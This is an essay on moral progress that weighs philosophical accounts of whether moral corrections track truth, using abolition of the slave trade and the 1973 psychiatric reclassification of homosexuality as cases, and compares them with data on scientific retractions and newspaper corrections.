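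Cofnas explains such cases by appealing to empathy. As governments suppress violence, people see less of it and become more sensitive to what remains. Crowds in medieval Europe watched executioners burn people alive. Their descendants came to object to public hangings and later, in many countries, to any executions. Cofnas argues that empathy does not track moral truth, because it evolved for helping relatives and trading favours.

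That seems hasty. A reader who weeps over *Uncle Tom's Cabin* learns, or at least vividly imagines, the truth that slaves suffer. An evolutionary explanation challenges only the inference from "this causes terrible suffering" to "this is wrong". If the reader's principles already condemn causing terrible suffering, empathy can reveal a real mistake whether or not moral realism is true.

Cofnas claims only to have shown that convergence on liberal values is about as likely without moral truths as with them, not to have refuted realism. If he is right, the trend by itself supports neither side.

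The philosopher Jeroen Hopster combines several causes. People absorb the values of those around them, and trade and empire put more societies in contact. Economies became more alike, and wage labour gave employers an alternative to slavery. Governments drew lessons from shared disasters and negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War. People who demand rights for themselves also face pressure to explain why others should not have them.

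Huemer objects to explanations of this last kind, because someone can care only about his own tribe without contradicting himself. Hopster agrees that consistency alone doesn't determine the direction of change, since a person can also become consistent by finding a reason to exclude more people. But he thinks that consistency and the other causes together explain the direction well enough. His explanation is less elegant than Huemer's because it relies on several causes instead of one, but historians often explain change that way.

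### Wealth and learning

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most of the moral change Huemer wants to explain has a single cause. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says that surveys of national values reveal a factor that rises with average wealth and covers much of this change. The factor is higher in richer countries, rises as a country grows richer, and jumps unusually when wealth does.

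Huemer considered whether prosperity makes people liberal, but objected that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure yet oppressed everyone else. Hanson replies that a society's wealth can have different effects from a person's. For instance, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Within a country, people who have more of the liberal factor are no richer on average than the rest.

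Alexander's dialogue describes one way wealth might do this. Many moral choices set a principle against a temptation, and rich societies face fewer temptations. Planters in the American South could make fortunes by using slaves to grow cotton. The northern climate didn't allow this, and opposition to slavery was concentrated in the North. One speaker predicts that people will suddenly start to respect animal rights once someone invents good laboratory-grown meat.

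This theory threatens Huemer's argument, but wealth is compatible with moral learning. People in rich countries also know more chemistry than people in poor ones, because their countries can afford schools and laboratories. Wealth could similarly help people notice moral errors, by giving them time to read or by removing a motive to overlook them. A northerner with no money in cotton may have judged slavery more accurately for that reason. To debunk the trend, Hanson would have to show that wealth would have pushed opinion the same way even if liberal values were mistaken.

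He also objects on grounds of probability theory. Rational people cannot expect new evidence to raise their confidence on average, because if they did, they should raise it at once. Suppose someone is 50% sure that slavery is wrong and is about to hear from a judge who is right 60% of the time. Her confidence is equally likely to become 60% or 40%, so on average she should expect it to stay at 50%. Rational opinion should therefore follow a random walk, but Huemer describes a steady trend.

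The objection is weaker than it looks. If slavery really is wrong, the judge will say so 60% of the time, and her average confidence afterwards will be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%, so an observer who already knew the answer would expect her confidence to rise. But a society does look irrational if it makes the same kind of discovery again and again without learning from the pattern. People who had admitted that they were wrong to persecute dissenters, and then to keep slaves, had some reason to wonder about their treatment of women. Huemer can say that bias slowed them down, which he already believes.

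### The contingency objection

Even if Huemer is right about the trend and its coherence, he still has to explain how anyone could detect a moral truth. He is a non-naturalist, meaning he thinks moral facts are not part of the natural world that scientists study. He also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that moral facts cause nothing, not even our beliefs about them.

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, bases an objection on this by replacing natural selection with culture in Street's dilemma. Upbringing, group loyalty, prejudice and fashion all influence moral beliefs, and could easily have led people to different ones. Without a connection between these influences and the non-natural moral facts, our beliefs could match the facts only by chance, and Leffler argues that any explanation of such a connection will be poor science. For example, Huemer's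 account gives no way to predict when reformers will grasp a moral truth, or to tell from outside whether they have grasped one or made a mistake.

The dilemma is harder to answer when the influence on our values is fashion rather than evolution. Some realists reply to Street that survival is good and evolution favours it, so evolved values were likely to be roughly right. No equally simple reply is available for fashion, because it has favoured nearly every moral view at some time.

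Huemer replies, much as Wiggins did, with the example of mathematics, whose facts don't cause anything either. But mathematicians can usually settle a dispute by checking a proof line by line, and they reach the same verdict in countries with very different customs. Moral reformers have no comparable procedure, so Huemer has to rely on the historical trend to show that their intuitions are reliable. If wealth or self-interest explains the trend just as well, he loses his main evidence that those intuitions are reliable.

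Leffler accepts that moral progress has happened and that moral beliefs can be true. The objection applies only to non-natural moral facts, so realists can avoid it if they hold that moral facts are among the ordinary causes of events.

### Moral facts as causes

*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) concedes that Cofnas has defeated Huemer's argument for non-natural moral facts. But Cofnas assumes that self-interest cannot track moral truth, and Arvan points out that some philosophers since Hobbes have held that moral truths are truths about what rational self-interest requires. If they are right, people who pursue their long-term interests are tracking moral truth, and Cofnas has described how they do so. Oppressed people have an interest in being treated better, and by protesting and rebelling they can make it in their oppressors' interest to treat them better.

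Oppression often benefits the oppressor, which is a problem for Arvan's theory. A slaveholder who lived comfortably on his slaves' work and died peacefully may have served his own interests very well, yet he still seems to have done wrong. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders benefit over a whole lifetime, and that this raises the question of whether moral norms apply to everyone in all circumstances. Many readers will think that a theory of morality should leave no doubt that the slaveholder did wrong.

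Andrés Luco identifies moral facts with natural facts that are less tied to self-interest. As Arvan summarises Luco's hypothesis, moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, and it works by judging what impartially promotes the well-being of everyone who interacts. Whether caning makes children's lives go worse is a natural fact, and that fact can have effects. It can make adults remember their schooldays with anger, which can lead them to complain about a newspaper column. Arvan asks why the evolved function of moral thinking should bind anyone who would rather be selfish. He suspects that Luco must either appeal to people's interests or bring back a non-natural "ought".

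In his 1997 essay *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, Joshua Cohen makes a more limited claim, that slavery's injustice contributed to its end. Slavery was unjust because it violated slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity so badly that they could never have reasonably agreed to it. Those interests also gave slaves reasons to resist, run away and work no harder than they had to, which made slavery costly to maintain and vulnerable in competition with societies that used free labour. Some free people also recognised the injustice and campaigned against it.

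Harman's objection applies here too, because one could say that the slaves' interests fully explain why slavery was unstable, and that its injustice played no part, like the light that flashes while the siren wakes the guard. Cohen has a better answer than Sturgeon had about the cat. He thinks slavery was unjust *because* it conflicted with those interests, so an explanation that cites the injustice picks out the features that made slavery unstable. Someone who doubts that the conflict amounted to injustice will still find the word "injustice" unnecessary, but can accept the rest of the explanation.

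Timing is a bigger problem, because slaves in ancient Rome had the same basic interests and slavery still survived there for centuries. Cohen claims only that injustice made slavery less viable in the long run, so he can leave economists and military historians to explain why it ended when it did. His mechanism also depends heavily on victims who can resist. Small children and farm animals can't organise resistance, so we should expect wrongs against them to last longer unless somebody else takes up their cause.

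### What the view predicts for corrections

Even if Huemer is right about the trend, a single correction may be weak evidence of error. Suppose that right and wrong moral claims are equally common, and that 600 of every 1,000 corrections remove a wrong claim while 400 remove a right one. A wrong claim is then only 1.5 times as likely to be corrected as a right one. Over a few centuries, the extra 200 wrong claims removed per 1,000 corrections could transform a society's morals, but there would still be a 40% chance that any one apology retracted a claim that was right. The predictions therefore concern large numbers of corrections over long periods.

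This view predicts that moral corrections in separate societies should run in the same direction. For example, if caning is wrong and people can find that out, writers in countries with little contact should mostly move from defending it to opposing it. The pressure view predicts the same shift wherever one country copies another, so only fairly isolated societies provide a good test, and few of those are left.

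Lasting reversals should also be rare. A society that has learned that torture is wrong might still use it in a panic, but its writers should not return to praising it for long. American officials who authorised waterboarding after 2001 insisted that it was not torture, which suggests that the correction still had some influence, although they may only have feared the penalty for saying otherwise. Poverty and danger would be a harder test. Alexander's dialogue predicts that the old illiberal morality would return at once if civilisation collapsed. If people had really learned that slavery is wrong, many of them should still believe it in a ruined economy, just as they would still believe that seven and five make twelve.

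The view also predicts that moral corrections will be consistent with one another. A columnist who stops defending caning because it is wrong to hurt people who cannot fight back should also reconsider flogging prisoners, even if no reader has complained about that. If complaints alone drive corrections, he has no reason to reconsider flogging until readers object to it. Huemer's rivals can explain some of this consistency too, since empathy and growing wealth would affect opinion on both subjects. Survey researchers have tried to predict which way opinion will move on particular issues, and their predictions may distinguish these explanations better than the broad trend can.

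## The view that moral corrections track evidence and consistency

On the third view, many moral corrections require neither social pressure nor the kind of moral fact Huemer believes in. The columnist may withdraw his defence of caning because he has learned that caned pupils do no better, noticed that he applied a principle unevenly, or listened for the first time to people who were caned.

### The parts of a moral judgement

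The columnist's argument might run as follows:

1. Caning makes slow pupils learn.
2. Teachers may hurt a pupil if that makes the pupil learn.
3. So teachers should cane slow pupils.

The first line is a factual premise that anyone can test by comparing schools that cane with schools that don't. The second is a value premise about what would justify hurting a child. The inference, the step from these two lines to the third, fails here even if both premises are true, because extra lessons might work just as well.

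No experiment can refute the value premise, but a critic can test it for consistency by asking the columnist whether an employer may also hit a slow worker.

*Vindicating Moral Progress?*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies a similar method to the judgement that being gay is unnatural and therefore wrong. The factual premise, that being gay is unnatural, is false on any ordinary meaning of the word, since homosexual behaviour is common in other species. The value premise, that unnatural things are wrong, would also condemn dental anaesthesia. Someone could reply that "unnatural" means contrary to the purpose of sex, but this saves the factual premise only by making it less factual, because zoologists can't check that claim.

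All this assumes that people hold the conclusion because of the premises. Often they reach the conclusion first and collect premises afterwards, so they can easily replace one that fails. A planter who learns that his slaves are miserable may start saying that they couldn't manage on their own.

### Power and protest

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson found much of this in American arguments about slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and asked slaveholders to imagine changing places with their slaves. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), Anderson concludes that such arguments largely failed. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule but deny that he was breaking it. In a podcast interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that many slaveholders genuinely thought they were doing right, and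 wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than the poor workers of the North.

Anderson argues that people with the power to force others to obey tend to confuse what they want with what is right, and can ignore the objections that would show them the difference. Even opponents of slavery made this mistake. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet demanded equal rights for women at once, but wanted most slaves to wait decades for their freedom. According to Tam's summary of Anderson in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet imagined that slaves freed suddenly would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly while they waited. He applied the right principle unevenly and used imagined facts to justify the difference.

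Anderson's remedy is contention, her term for escapes, strikes, boycotts, demonstrations and other resistance by the people a rule harms. Contention makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual, so they have to answer the complaint. It also gives them evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not travel south asking for masters, which was powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off. Slaves' service in wars also undermined the claim that they were unfit for freedom.

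Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that such techniques resemble double-blind trials in medicine, which stop doctors' hopes from affecting what they observe. She says we should trust moral conclusions more when people reach them this way, although they may still be false. So on her account, a society can correct a mistake through social pressure. This gives pressure a larger role than in the earlier example, where it only determined which claims people examined, because here the protest itself is part of the evidence.

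Protest against a moral claim is good evidence that the claim is wrong only if correct claims provoke less protest or survive it better. In the 1950s, crowds of white Americans protested against school desegregation with great conviction. Anderson can reply that these protesters already held power over their opponents, so their protest corrected no bias. That seems right, but a slaveholder could still object that she treats his interests as bias and his slaves' interests as evidence.

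Anderson's answer rests on contractualism, the view that right and wrong depend on principles that everyone could accept. If this view is right, a slave's refusal bears directly on whether slavery is wrong. But slaveholders refused to accept abolition too, so counting refusals can't show which side was right. Anderson needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody may claim a power over others that he would never let them have over him. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, says that we can avoid begging the question by judging a moral change by the process that produced it. We then don't have to assume that abolition was right, but we still need a value premise about whose refusal counts in order to choose a fair process.

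### The British slave trade

In 1787 Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society to abolish Britain's slave trade. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Anderson treats the campaign as a model of moral learning through protest, but the campaign influenced people in several ways, and these bear differently on whether the trade was wrong.

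Some of the case against the slave trade was factual evidence. Defenders of the trade said that it trained seamen for the navy. Clarkson went through the muster rolls of slave ships and found that their sailors died at a far higher rate than sailors in other trades. That would have been a good objection even for someone who cared nothing about the Africans on board.

Readers learned from testimony what the slave trade did to the enslaved. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, both former slaves, published books that helped refute the idea that Africans were naturally slavish. John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, described the cruelty he had seen in a pamphlet of 1788. He had a motive to stay silent, which makes him a more credible witness. Anderson cites him as someone whose conscience the movement awakened, but Tam notes that he may have changed his mind before the movement began and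 only found the courage to say so in 1788.

The petitions showed Parliament that hundreds of thousands of Britons objected, though the signatures could not show that anyone had suffered on a ship. Families who gave up sugar grown by slaves showed that they would make a small sacrifice for their objection. Anderson considers mass refusal of this kind strong evidence that people cannot jointly accept slavery. Tam replies that the signers were mostly white Britons. Her account requires the oppressed to take part directly and as equals, and black abolitionists were a small minority of the movement. The petitions were therefore better evidence of what Britons would tolerate than of what slaves would tolerate.

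Economic interest mostly favoured keeping the slave trade. But the historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the West Indian colonies were already in decline, so Britain had less to lose by abolition than it seemed. Tam follows later historians, who hold that national economic interest was not why Parliament passed the 1807 act. If they are right, the simplest version of the pressure view, that people condemn a practice once it stops being profitable, doesn't fit this case.

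Tam raises the more serious objection that Britons had little to learn. Most of them already thought slavery was wrong, but took the trade for granted as a necessary evil that kept the country prosperous. In Parliament, the trade's defenders avoided questions of justice and talked about money. Tam argues that the campaigners succeeded by changing what Britons thought national honour required. People who would not act on their private moral opinions acted once they felt the trade disgraced them as a nation.

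What defenders said in Parliament is only indirect evidence of what ordinary people believed. But if Tam is right, abolition still removed an inconsistency between what Britons thought and what they allowed, though argument alone had not been enough to remove it.

The timing of organised abolitionism is also hard to explain on the third view. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown attributes its start in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, Brown thinks the movement could easily never have happened, because no other society had produced a lasting campaign against slavery. All of those societies had evidence that slaves suffer, so a process that responded to it only once in several thousand years has very poor coverage, even if its corrections are accurate.

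### Solving problems and storing the solutions

Philip Kitcher, another pragmatist, treats morality as a kind of technology in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He suggests that early humans lived in small groups that kept breaking into conflict because people failed to respond to one another's wants, and that they invented moral rules to reduce these failures. For him, moral progress means doing this job better, not getting closer to a truth that was there all along. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he compares this with medicine, where doctors make progress by curing particular diseases and don't need a picture of perfect health.

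On Kitcher's account, a moral correction starts with a complaint. Society should uphold the complaint if everyone affected would uphold it in an ideal discussion, where no one had false beliefs and each took the others' wants seriously. This explains how a correction can be an improvement without matching a separate moral fact. But abolition also caused problems for slaveholders, and Kitcher can set these aside only because his ideal discussion requires slaveholders to care about their slaves. A slaveholder who doesn't care can ask why morality's original purpose should bind him, as Arvan asked about Luco's theory.

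In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer focuses more on how societies keep what they have learned than on how individuals reason. He argues that social movements, scientific findings and experiments with new ways of living produce moral gains, which laws and other institutions then preserve. For example, a generation that inherits a ban on slavery doesn't have to work out the case for it again. Sauer thinks these mechanisms make societies more likely to improve than to decline over time, and his explanation doesn't rely on moral facts.

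Sauer also has an unusual reply to realists who, like Huemer, infer moral truth from growing agreement. He denies that societies disagreed much about basic values to begin with, so he sees no convergence for moral truth to explain. The Blog of the APA describes supporting research by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who found that people in very different cultures value caring for family, returning favours, dividing things fairly and respecting property. If values are so widely shared, most moral disputes must be about facts or how to apply the values, and the third view would cover nearly all of them.

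That is probably too optimistic. In a Pew survey from 2020, 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. Sauer could answer that both groups value family and security but disagree about what threatens them. However, people can share such general values and still hold very different moral views. Slaveholders, for example, also believed in respecting property, but they counted people as property.

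Institutions can preserve mistakes as well as improvements. In the nineteenth century an American doctor invented a disease, drapetomania, to explain why slaves ran away. He classified their escapes, which were some of the best evidence against slavery, as a symptom. Activists and critics of psychiatry cited this example a century later, when American psychiatrists were arguing about another diagnosis.

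### Homosexuality in the psychiatric manual

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, in 1952. Psychiatrists had based this view largely on patients and prisoners, so the psychologist Evelyn Hooker recruited 30 gay men who were neither, and matched each with a heterosexual man of similar age, IQ and education. Two experts in the Rorschach inkblot test then rated the men's psychological adjustment without knowing who was gay (Hooker, 1957, *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual*).

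One expert rated 22 of the gay men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better, and the other rated 22 of the gay men and 19 of the heterosexual men that highly. Hooker then showed them the records in matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was gay. One expert got 17 of the 30 pairs right and the other got 18, when guessing would get about 15.

The study had clear limits. Hooker found the gay men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and excluded from both groups anyone who was in therapy or visibly disturbed. The two experts gave the same rating to only 19 of the 60 men. The Association for Psychological Science reports that when Hooker scored the tests herself, she found a few statistically significant differences, but they were too weak to tell the groups apart reliably.

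So Hooker's results can't show that gay men in general were as well adjusted as other men. But the prevailing opinion was that homosexuality in an adult was always a symptom of severe disorder, and a few dozen well-adjusted gay men are enough to refute that. Psychologists have since lost much of their confidence in inkblot tests, but her opponents were using the same test to diagnose homosexuality, so they could hardly dismiss it.

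For more than a decade, most psychiatrists ignored this research. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, calls gay activism the most significant catalyst for the change. Activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association responded by inviting some of them to speak. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" and described the discrimination that gay psychiatrists faced from their colleagues. These protests were also testimony from people who, according to the profession's theory, should have been seriously ill.

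The evidence still did not settle what a disorder is. According to Columbia Magazine, Robert Spitzer, who worked on the association's classifications, had once assumed that homosexuality was a severe illness. After hearing from activists and attending a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists, he reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly involved distress or impaired social functioning, while homosexuality often involved neither. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, describe his reply to colleagues who thought heterosexuality was simply the better way to function. He argued that if falling short of the best was enough for a disorder, consistency required the manual to list racism and religious fanaticism too.

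In December 1973 the association's trustees removed the diagnosis. Opponents demanded a referendum, and 58% of those who voted upheld the decision. The opponents then complained that only a quarter of eligible members had voted. Drescher puts the number of voters at 10,000, so the complaint would be accurate only if about 40,000 members were eligible.

The 1973 decision therefore had three parts. Hooker and other researchers supplied evidence against a factual premise. Spitzer changed the definition of "disorder", which was partly a choice about the word's purpose. The protesters got psychiatrists to look at the evidence and added some of their own.

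The same protest would probably not have removed a sound diagnosis. Critics of psychiatry were attacking the idea of mental illness itself in the same years, but schizophrenia stayed in the manual. The comparison is loose, though, because those critics did not disrupt meetings on behalf of people with schizophrenia.

Pressure from the other side also influenced the association. It replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to gay people who were distressed and wanted to change. Drescher describes this diagnosis and its successor as political compromises. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a mental disorder too, and the association dropped the later diagnosis in 1987.

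Someone can think homosexuality is healthy but wrong, so removing the diagnosis was not in itself a moral correction. The American Psychiatric Association's *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973) made the moral correction in the same month. It declared that homosexuality implies no impairment in judgement, reliability or ability to work, and "therefore" deplored discrimination in jobs and housing. The inference depends on an unstated moral premise, roughly that employers and landlords may turn people away only for reasons relevant to the job or tenancy. Most American psychiatrists presumably accepted that premise already, so correcting the factual error was enough to lead them to oppose discrimination.

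### When the facts are agreed

Sometimes correcting the facts isn't enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so consistent that he would want to be killed himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Such a man need not be wrong about any fact, and he makes no exception for himself, so if he is mistaken, the mistake is in his value premise.

A realist who still calls him mistaken has to explain how anyone could know that. Huemer appeals to intuition. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth, whose argument the Blog of the APA describes, looks instead at the conditions in which people form their values. In the World Values Survey, which covers almost 100 countries, support for free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance depends more on a society's wealth, education and access to information than on its religion or region. Nobody thinks poverty and ignorance are good conditions for mathematics or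 science, and Smyth argues it would be strange if they were the best conditions for forming moral beliefs.

This is a reasonable argument for trusting the moral opinions of educated societies a little more, but it is a weaker reply to the consistent Nazi. Education improves people's science by showing them experiments and proofs. If it improves their moral views by teaching them facts or introducing them to people they had feared, then it is correcting factual premises, which the third view already explains. Smyth's argument requires education to improve values even among people who already agree on the facts, and it is hard to say what education would show them.

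A sceptic would answer that nothing corrects a consistent value premise. The Nazi may change through a friendship or a breakdown, or he may die and leave grandchildren who find him appalling. When they write that he was wrong, they are applying their own premise, and if the Nazis had won the war, they might have written the opposite. The sceptic therefore thinks the pressure view is right about corrections of this kind.

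Anderson would reject how the question is framed. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that people often deliberate carefully, with all the information in front of them, and still regret their decision once they have to live with it. Experience can change what we value even when no one could have pointed out a mistake in our reasoning. Anderson (2014) finds something similar in *The Quest for Free Labor*. After emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had thought their own principles required.

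But experience can also make people crueller. Guards in a prison camp may start out squeamish and get used to the work. Anderson needs a standard that counts the abolitionists' change as learning and the guards' as corruption, and the sceptic will ask where that standard comes from.

It matters how common such cases are. American slaveholders worked hard to argue that their slaves were content, which suggests that few of them were willing to defend slavery without making factual claims in its favor. But the British defenders of the slave trade, if Tam is right, conceded most of the moral case against it and argued that the country needed the money. As Zachar and Kendler point out, the psychiatrists of 1973 could agree on a diagnosis while disagreeing about whether homosexuality was desirable. Parliament could not set aside its disagreement in this way, because even if its members had known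 every fact about the trade, they would still have had to decide how much suffering British prosperity could justify.

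## How closely retractions and errata follow factual error

All three views compare moral corrections with factual ones, on the assumption that journals and newspapers mostly correct errors and leave accurate statements alone. These publications' records are good enough to check at least part of that assumption.

### From complaint to database entry

A retraction usually begins when somebody complains. Readers write to the journal or post their doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. For example, critics of a birdsong study in *Nature* prompted its authors to test the pairs of synthetic songs they had used, which they had not done before publication. Retraction Watch's *Critics of birdsong study fight to be named in Nature’s retraction* reports that all three authors then agreed to retract the paper. Some authors come forward themselves. Retraction Watch's *Weekend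 reads* (2025) mentions a team who retracted and redid a study after realising that a fungus had contaminated their experiments.

The editor then decides whether the complaint is credible, and asks the authors for an explanation and often for their original data. If misconduct seems possible, the authors' university may also investigate. The editor has to judge whether the paper is reliable, while the university has to establish who was at fault and whether they acted deliberately. Editors have often waited for the university to finish before making their own decision, which can take years. Retraction Watch's *Cheers to 2025* (2025) describes how the US Office of Research Integrity spent ten years investigating one researcher's images. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which summarises a report from 2026, recommends that editors and universities share what they find but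 run their inquiries separately.

If the editor concludes that the paper is unreliable, the journal publishes a retraction notice and links it to the paper. Retraction Watch logs the notice and the reasons for it in a database that is now part of Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for articles. Other indexes copy the retraction label from that database.

In practice, correcting papers is often disorderly. In STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023), James Heathers, a scientist who hunts for errors in papers, compared the process to a bar fight in an old cartoon. In 2015 the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, later the president of Stanford, told the journal *Cell* about problems with images in one of his papers, and its editors decided to do nothing. *Science* agreed in 2016 to publish errata for two more of his papers but never did. The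 journal could not explain why, because it keeps emails for only five years. It retracted both papers in 2023, after student journalists drew attention to his work.

Journals handle complaints much more slowly than the National Academies want them to. The targets are for editors to assess a complaint within 4 weeks, publish at least an interim notice or be settling the outcome by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases within 25 weeks.

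### How much journals retract, and how much they miss

The Retraction Watch Database held over 63,000 retractions in early January 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), and Retraction Watch put the total above 68,000 later that year. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports that journals issued a record 14,000 or more notices in 2023 and over 9,000 in 2024. A separate count, RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, lists 6,844 notices for 2025, 18.5% fewer than the year before. Much of the 2023 peak came from one publisher, Hindawi, which retracted thousands of articles from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fabricated or stolen research.

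Retractions are rare relative to the size of the literature. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, analysed 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021. Journals have retracted about 0.12% of those from 2021. The risk that a paper would be retracted doubled about every 5.6 years over the period, and the median delay before retraction was recently about two years. In The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026), a group of researchers mention a *Nature* paper that was retracted after 22 years and nearly 4,500 citations. They also describe waiting almost two years for *Nature* to correct a study that had overstated the deforestation caused by rubber plantations.

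The doubling may reflect more fraud, more people looking for it, or both. In Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, compares it to cancer screening, where doctors find more of a disease once they start to screen for it. Differences between fields are just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues report 32 retractions per 10,000 papers in electrical engineering and computer science, about ten times the rate in physics, but physicists presumably don't make a tenth as many mistakes. Paper mills and the people who hunt for them both focus on some fields more than others.

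Retraction Watch's team estimates that about 1 paper in 50 deserves retraction, for error or on ethical grounds, according to Mother Jones' *Why are more studies being retracted?* (2023). If so, journals should retract 200 of every 10,000 papers. They retract 12, which is at most 6% of the papers that deserve it.

That estimate is rough. It rests partly on surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. A scientist who did this once may have published many sound papers, so the admissions by themselves suggest that fewer than 2% of papers are fraudulent. But some scientists won't admit to fraud even in an anonymous survey, and the admissions don't include honest mistakes. Even if only 1 paper in 200 deserved retraction, though, journals would be retracting less than a quarter of those that did.

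Journals miss so many errors partly because of legal pressure. Eugenie Reich, a lawyer for academic whistleblowers, told Mother Jones that authors may sue a journal over a retraction, whereas people who report an error are unlikely to sue it for doing nothing. Fear of a lawsuit slows editors down, but it also gives them a reason to be sure before they act. It probably lowers the number of errors they correct and raises the share of their corrections that are right. A columnist under attack for defending caning faces the opposite pressure, because he is penalized if he refuses to correct anything.

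### What a retraction withdraws

Bradford reports that misconduct and other ethical violations accounted for 60% of retractions as of April 2026. Zhou and colleagues attribute more than 6,400 retractions in 2024 and 2025 to fake peer review, in which someone rigs other experts' review of a paper. They also count 2,300 retractions involving paper mills and 1,800 involving manipulated citations, and many papers had several of these problems.

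None of these reasons implies that the paper's conclusion is false. If an author invented his reviewers, no competent person vetted the claim, but it could still be true. Fabricated data give readers no reason to believe a conclusion, but no strong reason to disbelieve it. A retraction therefore withdraws a paper's support for a claim and only sometimes shows that the claim was wrong. An erratum is more informative because it usually identifies the mistake and gives the right figure, as the notices about black plastic did.

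For a reader deciding what to believe, this matters less than it might seem. Someone whose only reason to believe that a gene causes cancer was a paper-mill article should drop the belief, even though nobody has refuted it.

### Whether readers take any notice

Even a justified correction may not change how often a paper is cited. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and three colleagues about 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran. In 2019 critics, some of whom later wrote the preprint, reported all 172 papers to the journals for suspected problems, including irregular data. Journals retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and other notices to 41, and left 70 unmarked. The notices appeared on average five years after publication.

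Citations to papers with and without notices followed much the same pattern, rising steadily, peaking about four to five years after publication, and then declining. Studd and colleagues found little evidence that any kind of notice made a meaningful difference.

They think the result applies generally, because 25 publishers were involved. Jodi Schneider, who directs an information-quality laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, is less convinced, and earlier research gives some support to her doubt. Jeffrey Furman, Kyle Jensen and Fiona Murray reported in 2012 that yearly citations to biomedical papers fell by about 65% after a retraction, allowing for the papers' age. Delay could explain much of the difference between the two findings, because by the time the journals acted on Asemi's papers, most of the drop in citations was probably going to happen anyway. Readers may also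 have come to distrust all of his work, which a comparison between his marked and unmarked papers would miss.

Scientists may cite a retracted paper to warn others about it, but Studd and colleagues say that in an earlier case they checked, the vast majority of later citations did not mention the problems. Part of the trouble is technical. For example, two publishers posted many of their notes about Asemi's trials only on the articles' own web pages, so people who found the papers through an index never saw them. Retracted papers also turn up in Wikipedia articles, in the text that developers use to train language models, and in US patents (Retraction Watch, *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*).

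Mark Hanson, an immunologist who studies publishing, told Bradford that retractions don't do much and that scientists move on from bad studies. He would prefer editors to attach a note of concern. Asemi's case doesn't fit his view well, because the notes worked no better than the retractions, and other scientists went on citing the papers for years.

### Newspapers

Newspapers have corrected an even smaller share of their mistakes, at least in the past. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher, sent articles from ten American daily newspapers to the reporters' sources and asked them to mark any errors. In his results, published in 2007, the sources found factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of these stories, or just under 2%.

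Many of the mistakes were minor, such as a wrong job title, and sources can be mistaken too. But a newspaper that corrected every serious error and ignored the trivial ones would probably still have corrected more than 23 of the 1,220 stories.

The figure is also nearly twenty years old. In 2012 Colin Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss newspaper stories they studied and 52% of the Italian ones, so American reporters were not unusually careless. None of these figures shows how often newspapers correct their mistakes now that they publish mainly online. An editor can fix a web article within minutes without publishing a notice. The text is then accurate, but people who read the first version don't learn of the error, and researchers have no notice to count.

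### The price of having been wrong

Factual errors damage reputations too. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, 2017) compared American biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted with similar researchers who did not. After a retraction, citations to a researcher's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Eminent scientists suffered more than obscure ones when the retraction involved misconduct, but eminence made no detectable difference when it involved an honest mistake.

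Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin, Brian Uzzi and Benjamin Jones had found something similar across the sciences in *The Retraction Penalty* (2013). After a retraction, citations to each of an author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with matched papers. Authors who had reported the error themselves had no such drop. Scientists who report their own mistakes may have been more careful all along, and their colleagues may have known it, so this doesn't prove that reporting an error protects a career.

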